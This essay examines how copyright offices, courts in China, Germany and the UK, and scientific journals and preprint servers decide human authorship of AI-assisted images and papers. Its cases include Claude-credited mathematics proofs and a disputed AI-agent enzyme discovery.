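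AI generated each new or modified element of the image from Keirsey's prompts, according to Winshel's *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* and Invoke's own description. Some accounts make Keirsey's role sound more manual than it was. Ladhani (2026), in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, describes Keirsey as manually erasing and adjusting parts of the image, and argues that simply instructing the software to make the changes would probably not have been enough. Yet the Office seems to have accepted something quite close to that.

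The registration is also somewhat at odds with the Office's view that picking one output from several is not creative, since each of Keirsey's edits ended with such a choice. Comparing the image to an anthology offers a way to reconcile the two. Picking one poem does not make someone an author, but someone who picks 35 and decides where each belongs may have made something original. The comparison holds only if the choices relate to each other, so the number of edits alone cannot establish originality.

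### Two pictures that look much alike

A more basic objection is that Keirsey didn't change very much. The Patry Copyright Blog compares the first AI image with the finished picture and finds "not much difference". Winshel also finds the two not markedly different and concludes that the threshold for registration is not high. Invoke itself wrote in its white paper that it wanted to see where the "floor" was and had not been trying to create a masterpiece.

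Some worry that Invoke got too much for ten minutes' work. The usual reply is that copyright protects only what the human contributed. Keirsey contributed an arrangement, so Invoke owns only the arrangement, and everyone else can use the parts. This is a good answer in principle, but it helps less in practice, because a business that receives a threatening letter about the picture may not know how little the certificate covers, and may not want to pay a lawyer to find out.

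Requiring a bigger visible change would not help much, because a user can click a button and have the model redraw an entire picture with almost no human choice involved. A small edit in a carefully chosen place may contain more authorship. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the user made the edit.

### What the video proved

Sometimes the finished work is good evidence by itself. Kashtanova made a later picture, "Rose Enigma", by giving an image generator a hand-drawn illustration, and the output clearly resembled it. Ladhani reports that the Office registered the drawing so far as it was "clearly perceptible" in the result. The Office had earlier refused to register "SURYAST", which Ankit Sahni made by having an AI program apply the style of Van Gogh's "The Starry Night" to a photograph Sahni had taken. The program had changed the photograph so much that the Office could not separate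 the human contribution from the rest.

Nobody could make that comparison for "A Single Piece of American Cheese", because Keirsey had not put in a drawing or a photograph. A viewer can't tell from the image whether Keirsey added the third eye or the model included it from the start. Even clear signs of inpainting would not prove that a person had done it. Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *SAGI*, automate work that people commonly do when inpainting, such as writing careful prompts and refining the results, so a picture could have 35 edited regions that nobody chose.

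The video filled this gap. According to Winshel, it showed the full interface, including Keirsey's selection of the components and the revised prompts. The Office could see the picture before an edit, where Keirsey made the change and which result Keirsey kept. It could not tell whether Keirsey had planned a third eye or just liked one that turned up. That matters less under this test than under the control test, since a collage artist can also come across a good picture by accident.

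Cooper (2025), in *Why the US Copyright Office's AI Copyrightability Report is dysfunctional*, calls the reliance on a time-lapse video an "absurd precedent". Cooper imagines an artist who finds an old hard drive full of songs and pictures but has no record of when they used AI to regenerate a few seconds of drums or fill in a murky corner. Separating the human parts from the AI parts would require click-by-click tracking of the whole creative process, and artists have little reason to keep records that could lead them to lose their rights.

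The Office does not require video, and Authors Alliance notes that registration requires no documentation on this question. Invoke needed more documentation because it had disclaimed the AI-generated material and could claim only the arrangement. Cooper's point about incentives is harder to answer, because Invoke disclosed its use of AI, was refused, and needed a video and a law firm to reverse the refusal. An applicant who didn't disclose its use of AI could probably have registered a similar picture without a video or a law firm.

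### A record that comes with the software

Invoke had a commercial reason to make this effort. In the same press release, it announced the registration and Provenance Records, a tool that records how a user made an image. The tool logs the models, reference images, settings and inpainting adjustments, and saves each accepted region as a separate layer. Invoke includes it by default for all users and embeds the data in every image they generate. The company says its business customers already use the tool to support their copyright claims (Invoke, 2025).

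Keirsey said that the registration and the tool together cleared "a major hurdle to industry-wide adoption". The white paper makes much the same sales pitch, that copyright protection is attainable "if you are using the right tools". The Patry Copyright Blog describes the exercise as a very savvy advertising campaign but still values it as a demonstration. It credits Provenance Records with letting Invoke show the Office what had changed, while PetaPixel and Winshel emphasise the video.

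Automatic records would answer part of Cooper's objection, since the artist with the old hard drive would no longer have to remember anything. But they would not show whether the artist had exercised any judgement, because someone who marked 35 regions at random and accepted the first result each time would get a layered file much like Keirsey's. The layers show what a user accepted, but an examiner also needs to see what the user rejected to tell whether they were making choices.

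## Courts in China and Europe that ask for proof of creative choices

Copyright in China and Germany does not depend on registration, so usually nobody examines how a person made an AI-generated picture until the maker sues someone for copying it. The maker then has to prove their part in making it, sometimes years later. Chinese courts apply an intellectual-investment test, under which the output must reflect the person's own choices in designing, prompting and adjusting it. Since the first ruling under this test, in November 2023, the courts have become much stricter about how a claimant proves those choices.

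### A portrait made in four runs

On 24 February 2023, Li Yunkai used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu as an "AI illustration". A blogger named Liu soon used it to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that linked it to Li's account, and Li sued. The Beijing Internet Court's judgment in *Li v. Liu* (2023) describes step by step how he made the image, based on a video in which he repeated the process.

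Li first downloaded two files that other people had shared, a model for realistic Asian portraits and a small add-on called "hanfugirl". His prompt asked for a lifelike colour photograph of a "Japan idol" with dreamy black eyes and reddish-brown plaits, in the golden light before sunset. In the negative prompt, which lists what to leave out, Li wrote the first few terms himself to exclude paintings, cartoons and anything else unlike a photograph. He copied the rest, more than a hundred terms, from a forum. He may not have read them closely, because they exclude "grain" and his own prompt asks for film grain.

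He then set the seed and a few other parameters and generated a picture. He made three changes and generated a new picture after each. He set the add-on's weight to 0.75, lowered the seed by one, and added nine terms to the prompt, including "shy", "cool pose" and "masterpiece". He published the fourth picture.

The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70), a tenth of what Li had claimed. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that Li waived the money because he cared more about the standard the court had set.

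### Why the court counted his choices

Chinese law defines a work as an original intellectual achievement, and the court considered intellectual achievement first. It found that Li had put thought into the picture by deciding how to present the woman, choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and selecting the result that met his expectations. Originality also requires personal expression, which the court thought more likely the more a user's request differs from other people's and the more specifically it describes the picture's elements and composition. It found that Li had designed the woman through his prompts and the layout through his parameters, and that his later adjustments reflected his taste and judgement.

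The court accepted that the model had drawn almost all the lines and colours. The US Copyright Office would probably have rejected Li's claim on that basis, since a woman with plaits at dusk is an idea that many different pictures could express. But the Beijing judges treated the description as part of Li's expression, even though the model had filled in the details.

The judges also considered the comparison with a commissioned artist, which the US Office uses against people like Allen, and drew the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that an artist has a will of their own and puts their own judgement into a painting, while a model has no free will and is not a legal person, so the only possible creator was a human using a tool. This shows that the model is not the author, but it does not quite show that the user is, because the picture might have no author. The judges' other argument, that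 copyright should encourage people to create with new tools, better explains the result, although it would also support copyright for someone who typed a single sentence.

At the trial, Li changed individual prompts and parameters and got different pictures. The court concluded that the portrait was not a "mechanical" achievement, as it would be if it came from a formula that gives everyone the same answer. Zhu Ge, the presiding judge, later said that people who design different prompts get different results, and that the difference can reflect original intellectual input (quoted in Huanqiu).

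### Claimants without records

In March 2025, another Chinese court announced a similar result in a case about a picture of half a heart on a city waterfront. Like Allen, the claimant, a designer named Lin, had used Midjourney and Photoshop, according to the National Law Review's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* (2025). Lin said he had revised the keywords dozens of times to adjust the size, number, lighting and shape of the heart balloons. He then repaired the heart by hand in Photoshop and put it back into the AI tool for further rounds, as Huanqiu's *AI生成作品究竟有没有著作权* reports. He had registered the picture in 2023, but the main dispute at the trial was still whether he owned any copyright.

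On 19 March 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, in the same province, ruled against a claimant named Feng. She had used Midjourney to make pictures of three butterfly-shaped children's chairs with a jelly-like texture. She posted the pictures with her prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers. After negotiations with her failed, several defendants used her published prompts to generate similar designs, revised them over several rounds and sold the chairs.

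When the judge asked Feng to repeat her process, the same prompts produced completely different pictures, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. The court took the differences as a sign that the designs did not express her choices. It also required clear documentation of the process and evidence of distinctive choices and modifications, such as refined prompts or adjusted parameters. Feng could not show enough of either, and she lost again on appeal. Copyright did not protect the prompts themselves, China Law Insight notes, so the defendants could reuse them.

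Lawyers disagree about how much the courts' standard has changed. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a shift to a stricter standard centred on evidence. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) argues that the principle stayed the same and only the facts differed, since Li and Lin had refined their pictures while Feng claimed copyright in her first outputs. Both can be right, because a court can keep the same test and demand better proof that a claimant meets it.

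The Beijing court that had ruled for Li asked for proof of creative choices in a case about a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant". The claimant, Zhou, said a technology company had used the picture in its promotions without permission. The company, a former business partner of Zhou's, replied that they had chosen the material and the prompts together. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains that Zhou produced no records from the original process, only a re-creation made during the lawsuit. Zhou had used a software function that generates descriptive words from a picture, so the words were based on the finished image, but the court wanted to see the original prompts. It rejected the re-creation because it found that it lacked consistency and comparability with the original process, according to Linklaters'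 *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works*. Zhou lost both the case and the appeal.

Li's video was also a re-creation, so the court does not seem to object to re-creations as such. But Li still had his prompts, parameters and model files, and running them again produced the disputed portrait. Liu, who had found the portrait online and could not say where it came from, was also an easier opponent than Zhou's former partner, who claimed a share in the prompts.

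One of the court's judges, Wang Yanjie, advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and versions, along with a record of what they selected and modified. Wang reasoned that generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so a court has to look more closely for the original part. The court has not abandoned its earlier ruling. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of typical AI cases dated six days before the court announced the pendant decision, lists Li's case first.

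China's highest court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 but left open whether AI-generated content is copyrightable, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Lower courts have still ruled on the question. A court in Guangzhou sentenced two people for illegally recording and reselling more than 1,700 AI-generated short dramas, and confirmed that such works can have copyright if people put significant intellectual effort into them (Rouse's *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (2026)).

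### Three logos in Munich

In Germany, a claimant lost even though he produced the kind of record that Judge Wang recommends. AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a local court's judgment of 13 February, concerns three logos he had generated with AI and used on his website. An acquaintance copied them onto another site. The two had already argued about whether AI products could have copyright, and the claimant had told the acquaintance about the logos and warned of a lawsuit. The court suspected that the two were litigating partly out of academic interest, but both insisted that the dispute was real.

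EU law protects an object only if it reflects its author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. For an AI output, the court required the creative elements in the prompts to "dominate" the result, so that the object as a whole counts as the user's own original creation. Picking one output from several is not enough, and neither is giving general instructions, however many, that leave the design to the AI. The court gave no credit for time, care or a subscription to the premium version. It put the burden of proof on the claimant.

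The court quickly rejected the claim to a logo of a laptop and a law book, because the prompt was a two-line request for something simple but unusual. The prompt for the second logo, an envelope in front of a building with columns, was 1,700 characters long, but much of it told the AI to be creative without saying what to create. It asked for a "distinctly original" design in navy blue and any other colours the AI might consider "a good fit", and let the AI choose waves, rays or pulsing shapes to represent alerts. The court considered this little different from a written order to a human designer.

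The third logo, a handshake with a bell, is a harder case. The claimant picked one of four suggestions and then gave at least seven further instructions. Some corrected mistakes, such as fingers of the wrong colour, and others were vague, such as "make the bell look more artistic". But he also asked for darker skin on the hand in a suit sleeve and lighter skin on the hand without a sleeve to represent diversity, which was a decision about what the picture shows. The court accepted that some instructions were detailed but thought they had at most a minor influence on features the AI had already shaped.

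The Beijing court might well have protected the handshake, and the Munich court might have refused to protect Li's portrait. Li made fewer changes than the German claimant, and his instruction "masterpiece" was no more specific than the claimant's "more artistic". The Beijing court asked whether Li had made choices of his own, while the Munich court required the claimant's choices to outweigh the AI's part. People who only type prompts will rarely meet the Munich requirement. Other German courts do not have to follow a local court, however, and because the definition of a work comes from EU law, the EU's Court of Justice may eventually set a different threshold.

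### The British rule about arrangements

A British rule largely avoids the question of creative choices. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. For generative AI, this will usually be the person who enters the prompts, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. On that reading, Feng could perhaps have owned the copyright in her chairs, and the Munich claimant the copyright in his laptop logo. Neither would have needed a history of their revisions, because authorship under the rule depends only on who arranged for the work's creation.

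The British rule for works with no human author is less generous than it looks. Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* reports that a government consultation found the rule uncertain and that few people relied on it. The rule is uncertain partly because British law also requires an artistic work to be original, which is hard to assess when the work has no human author.

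The rule may not last. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reviewed the results of the consultation. According to Artquest's *Copyright and AI progress*, the government intends to remove the protection because "copyright should focus on human creativity", but has deferred this while it monitors how people use the rule. Mondaq notes that the government made no firm commitment, so section 9(3) appears to still be in force. Under the government's preferred approach, AI-assisted works would keep their copyright if a human had contributed creatively (European Audiovisual Observatory (2026)). British courts would then have to decide how much contribution is enough, as the courts in Beijing and Munich did.

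### Making the same picture twice

Li could reproduce his picture, which helped his case, while Feng's failure to reproduce hers hurt her case. The difference may have been little more than that Li knew his seed. With her original seed, Feng might have generated nearly identical chairs in court without making any further choices about them.

If re-running a claimant's inputs produces the same picture, that is good evidence that the claimant's record is genuine but poor evidence that the claimant controlled the result. Anyone who runs Li's files with his prompts and seed should get his portrait, even if they have never thought about what it should look like.

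A re-run that fails to reproduce the picture is more informative, at least about the prompt. When Feng's words produced very different chairs, the court could see how much the prompt had left unspecified. But people also shape pictures in ways that a re-run does not capture. Lin could hardly get exactly the same heart by repeating dozens of revisions and a repair by hand. Painters are considered authors even though they can rarely paint the same picture twice.

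Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author* argues that randomness does not rule out authorship in Germany any more than in the US, and gives the example of a window in Cologne Cathedral. The painter Gerhard Richter chose 72 colours and the rules for mirroring the patterns, and a computer arranged the 11,263 squares of glass. Where the arrangement happened to look like numbers or faces, Richter changed it. Another run might have produced a different window, but it would still have followed his colours and rules. German courts have treated the window as a protected work, but they did so because nobody disputed it, so the case shows little about how they would rule if someone did.

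Reproducibility also becomes less useful with time. To repeat his process, Li needed the model, the add-on, the right parameters and a particular version of a software package that a user of the video site Bilibili had shared. He could still generate pictures for the judges six months later because he could run the software himself. Someone who uses a hosted service depends on the company to keep the old version available. Copyright lasts for decades, and if the company withdraws that version, an honest claimant with perfect notes may be unable to reproduce anything. A court that counted this against the claimant would be penalizing them for the company's decision.

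Li's demonstration at the trial would have been a better test if he had kept the seed fixed and predicted each result. The judges noted that the pictures changed when he changed the inputs, but a new seed would have changed them too. He had added "viewing at camera" to his prompt, for example, so he could have predicted that those words would make the woman look towards the viewer, then run the software with and without them. If several such predictions had come true, the judges would have had evidence that his words controlled those features. They would still have needed his original records to know whether he had used that control in February, and those records would remain useful after the model was gone.

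## Journal authorship rules and a mathematics paper signed by an AI

The courts in Beijing and Munich asked how a claimant had shaped a picture, but scientific journals rarely ask anything similar. They apply an accountability test, under which a human must be able to answer for the whole work and must have agreed to do so. The test gives much less weight to how much of the work the human produced.

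On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper signed by its model Claude. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The main journal rules all bar Claude from being its author, but it is harder to say which human could be.

### Four criteria for an author

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

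1. Substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Final approval of the published version.
4. Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

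A language model can draft a paper, and after this year's mathematics it is hard to deny that one can contribute substantially to a result. But it fails the last two criteria, approval and accountability. A model can output the words "I approve this version", but approval matters because it commits someone, and nobody can hold a model to a commitment. If a reader finds an error two years later, the journal needs a person who will investigate it and who has a reputation to lose. An editor could ask the model to investigate, and it might find the mistake, but it would lose nothing by having made it.

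The ICMJE explains that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, gave a similar reason in 2023. In an announcement that infoDOCKET reposted, it added that a program cannot agree to the site's terms and conditions.

Under these criteria, writing the text is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorship. Someone who only helps with the writing, edits the language, raises money, or provides general supervision of the research group does not qualify. But someone who critically reviews a draft meets the second criterion as fully as the person who wrote it, so humans could still qualify as authors if an AI system wrote every sentence.

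Only the first criterion still requires a substantial human contribution. The ICMJE doesn't define "substantial", and it leaves the authors to decide who qualifies. Editors are not supposed to make that decision. If the authors cannot agree, the institution where they did the work should investigate.

If a researcher takes no part until an AI system has produced a finished result, then checks it line by line, the check counts as critical review, which meets only the second criterion. In a medical study, the researcher could perhaps also claim to have analysed or interpreted data, especially if checking meant re-running the analysis and deciding what the results showed. A mathematical proof usually has no data to interpret, and referees also check proofs without becoming authors.

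### What the January 2026 update requires

In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added Section V, on AI, to its recommendations. The section has separate guidance for authors, reviewers and editors.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals to require authors to disclose at submission how they used AI, in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments, and help with data collection, analysis or figures belongs in the methods. Humans are responsible for everything they submit, so they should carefully review and edit what the AI generated. They must be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-generated text and images, and they may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

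Much of the new section repeats the ICMJE's section on authorship, because some readers look up only the part they need. It adds a warning that nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances. It does not require authors to submit their prompts or to grade the AI's share of the work, as one conference has asked them to do. Editors therefore rely on what authors choose to disclose about AI use, much as the Copyright Office relies on what applicants disclose.

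### Nature, Science and arXiv

*Nature* announced its rule in a January 2023 editorial, *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science*. The journal does not accept a language model as an author, because a model cannot be held accountable for the work. Authors who use one should document this in the methods or acknowledgments, though the journal's publisher does not require them to declare AI-assisted copy editing.

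The *Science* journals also exclude AI from authorship, according to Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*. They require authors to mention AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and to name the model. A paper in *Science* also may not cite a source that has an AI tool as author or coauthor.

arXiv has the simplest rule. Its policy, which UKSG reposted, tells authors to report significant use of AI as the standards of their field require, and not to list an AI tool as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". None of these AI rules limits how much of a paper the AI may produce.

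arXiv has lately put a penalty behind the signature. Authors who submit clear evidence of unchecked AI output now face a one-year ban, as Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in posts that Research Information reported in May 2026. The Decoder adds that authors must get any later submissions through peer review first. Dietterich's examples of such evidence were invented references and comments that the model had left in the text, such as an offer of a 200-word summary. Some researchers worried that people might abuse the rule by listing coauthors falsely.

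This penalty catches people who signed without looking at the paper, but it would miss someone who deleted the chatbot's comments, confirmed that the references exist and read nothing else.

A signature also takes almost no time, which has become a problem. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv's moderators could once rely on a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, but AI has removed it. On 1 October, as a stopgap, arXiv tightened its limits on how often anyone may submit. The limits are presumably meant to protect the moderators, but they also work as a crude check on accountability, since nobody can seriously answer for a new paper every day.

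openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), which covers the preprint servers for biology and medicine, requires every author to be a verifiable human affiliated with an organisation that openRxiv can turn to if someone alleges fraud. Authors who use AI must also "shape, review, stand behind and have intellectual input into the interpretation" of the work. A person who only signs would fail this requirement, though the evidence openRxiv mentions is again obvious, such as large numbers of fabricated references or a discussion section written entirely by AI.

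### Who could sign Claude's paper

The invariant subspace problem concerns bounded linear operators on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with well-behaved lengths and angles. An operator is a rule that moves every point of the space to some point in it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the one containing only zero. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

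According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic credited an internal Claude research model with the paper and a formal version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic credited its researchers with reading and confirming the argument and improving its presentation.

The ICMJE's criteria do not bind mathematics journals, but applying them here would oddly leave a correct and important paper without an author, much as Allen's picture has no owner. Claude fails the third and fourth criteria, which require an author to approve the paper and answer for it. The researchers could meet both, and could meet the second by reviewing the paper. On this description, however, they fail the first, because confirming a proof and improving its presentation do not contribute to its conception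 or design. The ICMJE says that people who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgments.

Someone at Anthropic presumably chose the problem, and choosing a problem can be part of conceiving a study. But this problem was famous, and giving a famous problem to a powerful model takes little insight. An earlier case shows how little a person may contribute. Anthropic (2026) wrote in August that a member of staff had set Claude "an unreasonable challenge", a real attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, and two of the company's mathematicians studied and validated its paper. The staff member had asked for an attempt at the hypothesis itself, not this result, so it is hard to see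 what the person conceived.

arXiv's policy leads to a simpler answer. Any of the researchers could sign Claude's paper, provided they took full responsibility for it and reported what the model had done. Even so, Boboris describes arXiv's policy as letting authors employ AI "as a tool in support of their research", and it is a stretch to call Claude a tool in support of research that it did itself.

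Mathematicians have their own norm. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 survey replies, says authors have a duty to understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It warns that AI can now produce arguments that the person who wrote the prompt can't understand or verify. Under this norm, the researchers who worked through Claude's five pages have a better claim to sign than under the ICMJE's criteria, while a manager who had set the problem and trusted the proof checker would have a worse one.

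Understanding a result cannot by itself make someone its author, though. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of Claude's construction and could probably answer questions about it in a seminar as well as anyone, but Badea is the author of the walkthrough, not of the discovery. The walkthrough may also give mathematicians something to cite if they want to build on the result in a journal with a rule like that of *Science*, where they could not cite a paper whose named author is Claude.

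### A proof that overtook its author

Twelve days before Claude's paper appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He worked on it with Claude, guiding the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in his November 2026 article *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits the proof to the mathematician, with help from the company's AI tool.

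Under the journal rules, ABC News would be right about the byline. Guiding the approach is a contribution to the design of the work, and probably a substantial one, so Alpöge can meet all four of the ICMJE's criteria if he approves the paper and takes responsibility for it. No rule requires an author to have found the last step, or most of the steps, so he can qualify even though Claude was ahead of him at the end. A senior scientist whose student makes the decisive discovery is in a similar position, except that the student is also named as an author.

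The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, and a version of 76,000 lines followed within the week. arXiv's policy treats a signature as a personal guarantee of a paper's contents, but Alpöge's guarantee adds almost nothing to the check here, because in vouching for the whole proof he is vouching for the software that checked it. That software is far more reliable than a tired reader.

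### What is left to answer for

In *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, a Russian news report on the invariant subspace paper, Antipov (2026) observes that the machine check succeeded and that it is now the scientific community's turn. If the proof is correct, the community may seem to have little left to do.

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to compare that statement with the problem mathematicians had in mind. Go Check Yourself spent much of its audit on this comparison. It confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which Per Enflo and Charles Read had already published counterexamples in the 1980s. It also removed the condition that the subspace be closed, and the proof no longer passed, as it should have, because the altered statement is false. The auditors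 then ran the original proof through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it.

Go Check Yourself notes that two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, contradict Claude's theorem. A proof checker does not show where the earlier arguments went wrong, nor does it detect when a paper fails to credit the people whose ideas it uses. When OpenAI published a batch of AI-written mathematics in October, volunteers set up a public repository to repair the incomplete citations and unclear proofs, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 031*. Readers could have asked an accountable author to make those repairs.

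Still, outsiders did most of this work without anyone promising to be accountable. Go Check Yourself could audit the proof, and Badea could explain it, because Anthropic had published the files. For checking that a formal proof is correct, publishing everything is a good substitute for having an author who answers questions, and perhaps better. It does not help with questions about how the result came about, because the finished files do not record that.

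### Who directed the search for an enzyme

A dispute in biology shows how hard those questions can be. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The announcement suggested that the agents had needed little direction.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more probable that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had already said that Claude was not trained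 on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team could not see them, The New York Times reported in September in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

Several accounts fit these facts. The agents may have found the system unaided, since two groups searching the same databases can easily find the same thing. Or Anthropic's biologists may have pointed the agents towards a promising family of enzymes for reasons of their own. The announcement doesn't show which happened. To find out, an outsider would need the instructions people gave the agents, every intervention during the 21 hours, and a record of which leads the agents dropped and who told them to.

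Allen and Li wanted to show that they had contributed a great deal, because copyright depended on it, so the courts and the Copyright Office looked for exaggeration of the human part. A company that sells AI has the opposite incentive, since a discovery by 950 agents is a better advertisement than a discovery by a team of biologists with good software. Journal rules require authors to disclose AI use but don't address authors who overstate it. If Mestre is right, the people who guided the search would have a strong claim to authorship under the ICMJE's first criterion, and Anthropic's account would have given them too little credit. The ICMJE would leave a disagreement over their authorship to the institution where the work took place, which is Anthropic.

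Mathematicians face the same difficulty. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, writes that it is unclear how much human interaction lay behind two recent AI results, a preprint on the Navier-Stokes problem and the solution of the Jacobian conjecture. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines an AI system that reaches a new theorem after hundreds or thousands of prompts. The system generates the mathematics, while a person chooses the problem, guides the exploration and selects the final argument. Trombetti proposes a public forum where mathematicians would examine, correct and attribute such results. The forum could work well for checking the mathematics, but for attribution it would depend on whatever records the person had kept, as the Chinese courts do.

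### Whether to name the AI

The best reason to name an AI system as an author is that readers want to know who did what. A byline that lists only the researchers who checked Claude's proof would mislead readers about where the idea came from. Max Lieblich, a mathematician at the University of Washington, also objects to the word "disclosure", which Lieblich thinks builds shame into the rule. As Torres summarises the argument, Lieblich would treat an AI system's contributions like a human's, with coauthorship for a substantive contribution and an acknowledgment for mere assistance. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks it should matter less who makes a discovery. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Juhász argues that the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both.

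Journal editors reply that authorship is more than credit. In a 2023 joint statement, Kaebnick, Rasmussen and other editors give the usual argument that responsible publishing requires authors to be accountable for what they write, and that a generative AI tool cannot be. If a paper with an AI coauthor turned out to contain plagiarism, the human coauthors could say that the AI wrote that section, and nobody would answer for it. The ICMJE expects authors to know which coauthor is responsible for which part, so the problem would be worst in the parts the AI wrote.

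Lieblich is mostly concerned with credit, while the editors are mostly concerned with blame, and a byline has always assigned both. Journals could separate the two without changing who may be an author. A contribution statement can credit Claude with finding the argument, as the one in *The Novelty Bottleneck* did for Claude's smaller part, while a human takes responsibility. That answers most of Lieblich's complaint, but it doesn't help when no human meets the first criterion. To publish Claude's paper, a journal would have to relax that criterion or accept a guarantor in place of an author.

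Hexagon, a new repository for mathematics, lists each work as "contributed by" a person, which avoids calling that person the author. Separate labels show whether a human wrote most of the text and how much of it a human understands. A paper could therefore have AI-written text, a human who understands all of it and a named person to contact. Hexagon does not peer-review papers, and its labels are only as reliable as the information behind them.

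Others want to reserve authorship for people who did the work. The 808 members of the Association for Human Mathematics commit to publishing only their own writing, and 532 of them also promise not to use AI models in their research. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would allow AI but give humans no credit for anything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a human did it by hand. Humans would still get credit for indispensable input, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility. This standard is much stricter than anything in the journal rules. It also changes with the technology, because a clever proof that earned full credit in January might earn none in December if a standard tool can find it by then.

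Dolores-Cuenca's main worry explains why journals might want to keep a requirement like this. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake research papers to scientists who want their names on them, and they account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. Dolores-Cuenca imagines one that trains an algorithm to pick important mathematical questions, has AI systems attempt them all, and produces papers on the few they solve. Those papers would be genuine. A buyer could run the proof through a checker, study it, sign it and honestly answer every question about it except where it came from. Such a buyer would satisfy arXiv's rule on responsibility as well as Alpöge does. Only the ICMJE's first criterion clearly excludes the buyer, and the journal would have only the buyer's word on whether it was met.

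## A conference that asked authors to grade the AI's share

Journals mostly take authors' word about their use of AI and rarely ask for more than a sentence or two. Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, asked authors to grade the AI's share of the work. Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI organised it, and every paper had to have an AI system as its main author. According to the conference's home page, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the usual ban on AI authors encourages researchers to hide or minimise what AI contributed. By removing that incentive, the organisers hoped to see more clearly how people and AI divide the work.

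People could be co-authors, but only as advisers. Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities*, a page of answers for prospective authors, let human co-authors offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, while the AI did the coding, figures and writing. The organisers did not want papers that people had mostly produced themselves.

### Four stages and four grades

Authors graded the AI's part in each of four stages of their research:

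- A: at least 95% human
- B: 50–95% human
- C: 50–95% AI
- D: at least 95% AI

They also explained each grade in a few sentences. *LECTOR* (2025), a paper about an algorithm that schedules vocabulary revision, includes a completed checklist.

| Stage | What it covers | Grade | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis development | Background research and the idea itself | C | Gave the initial direction and some existing papers |
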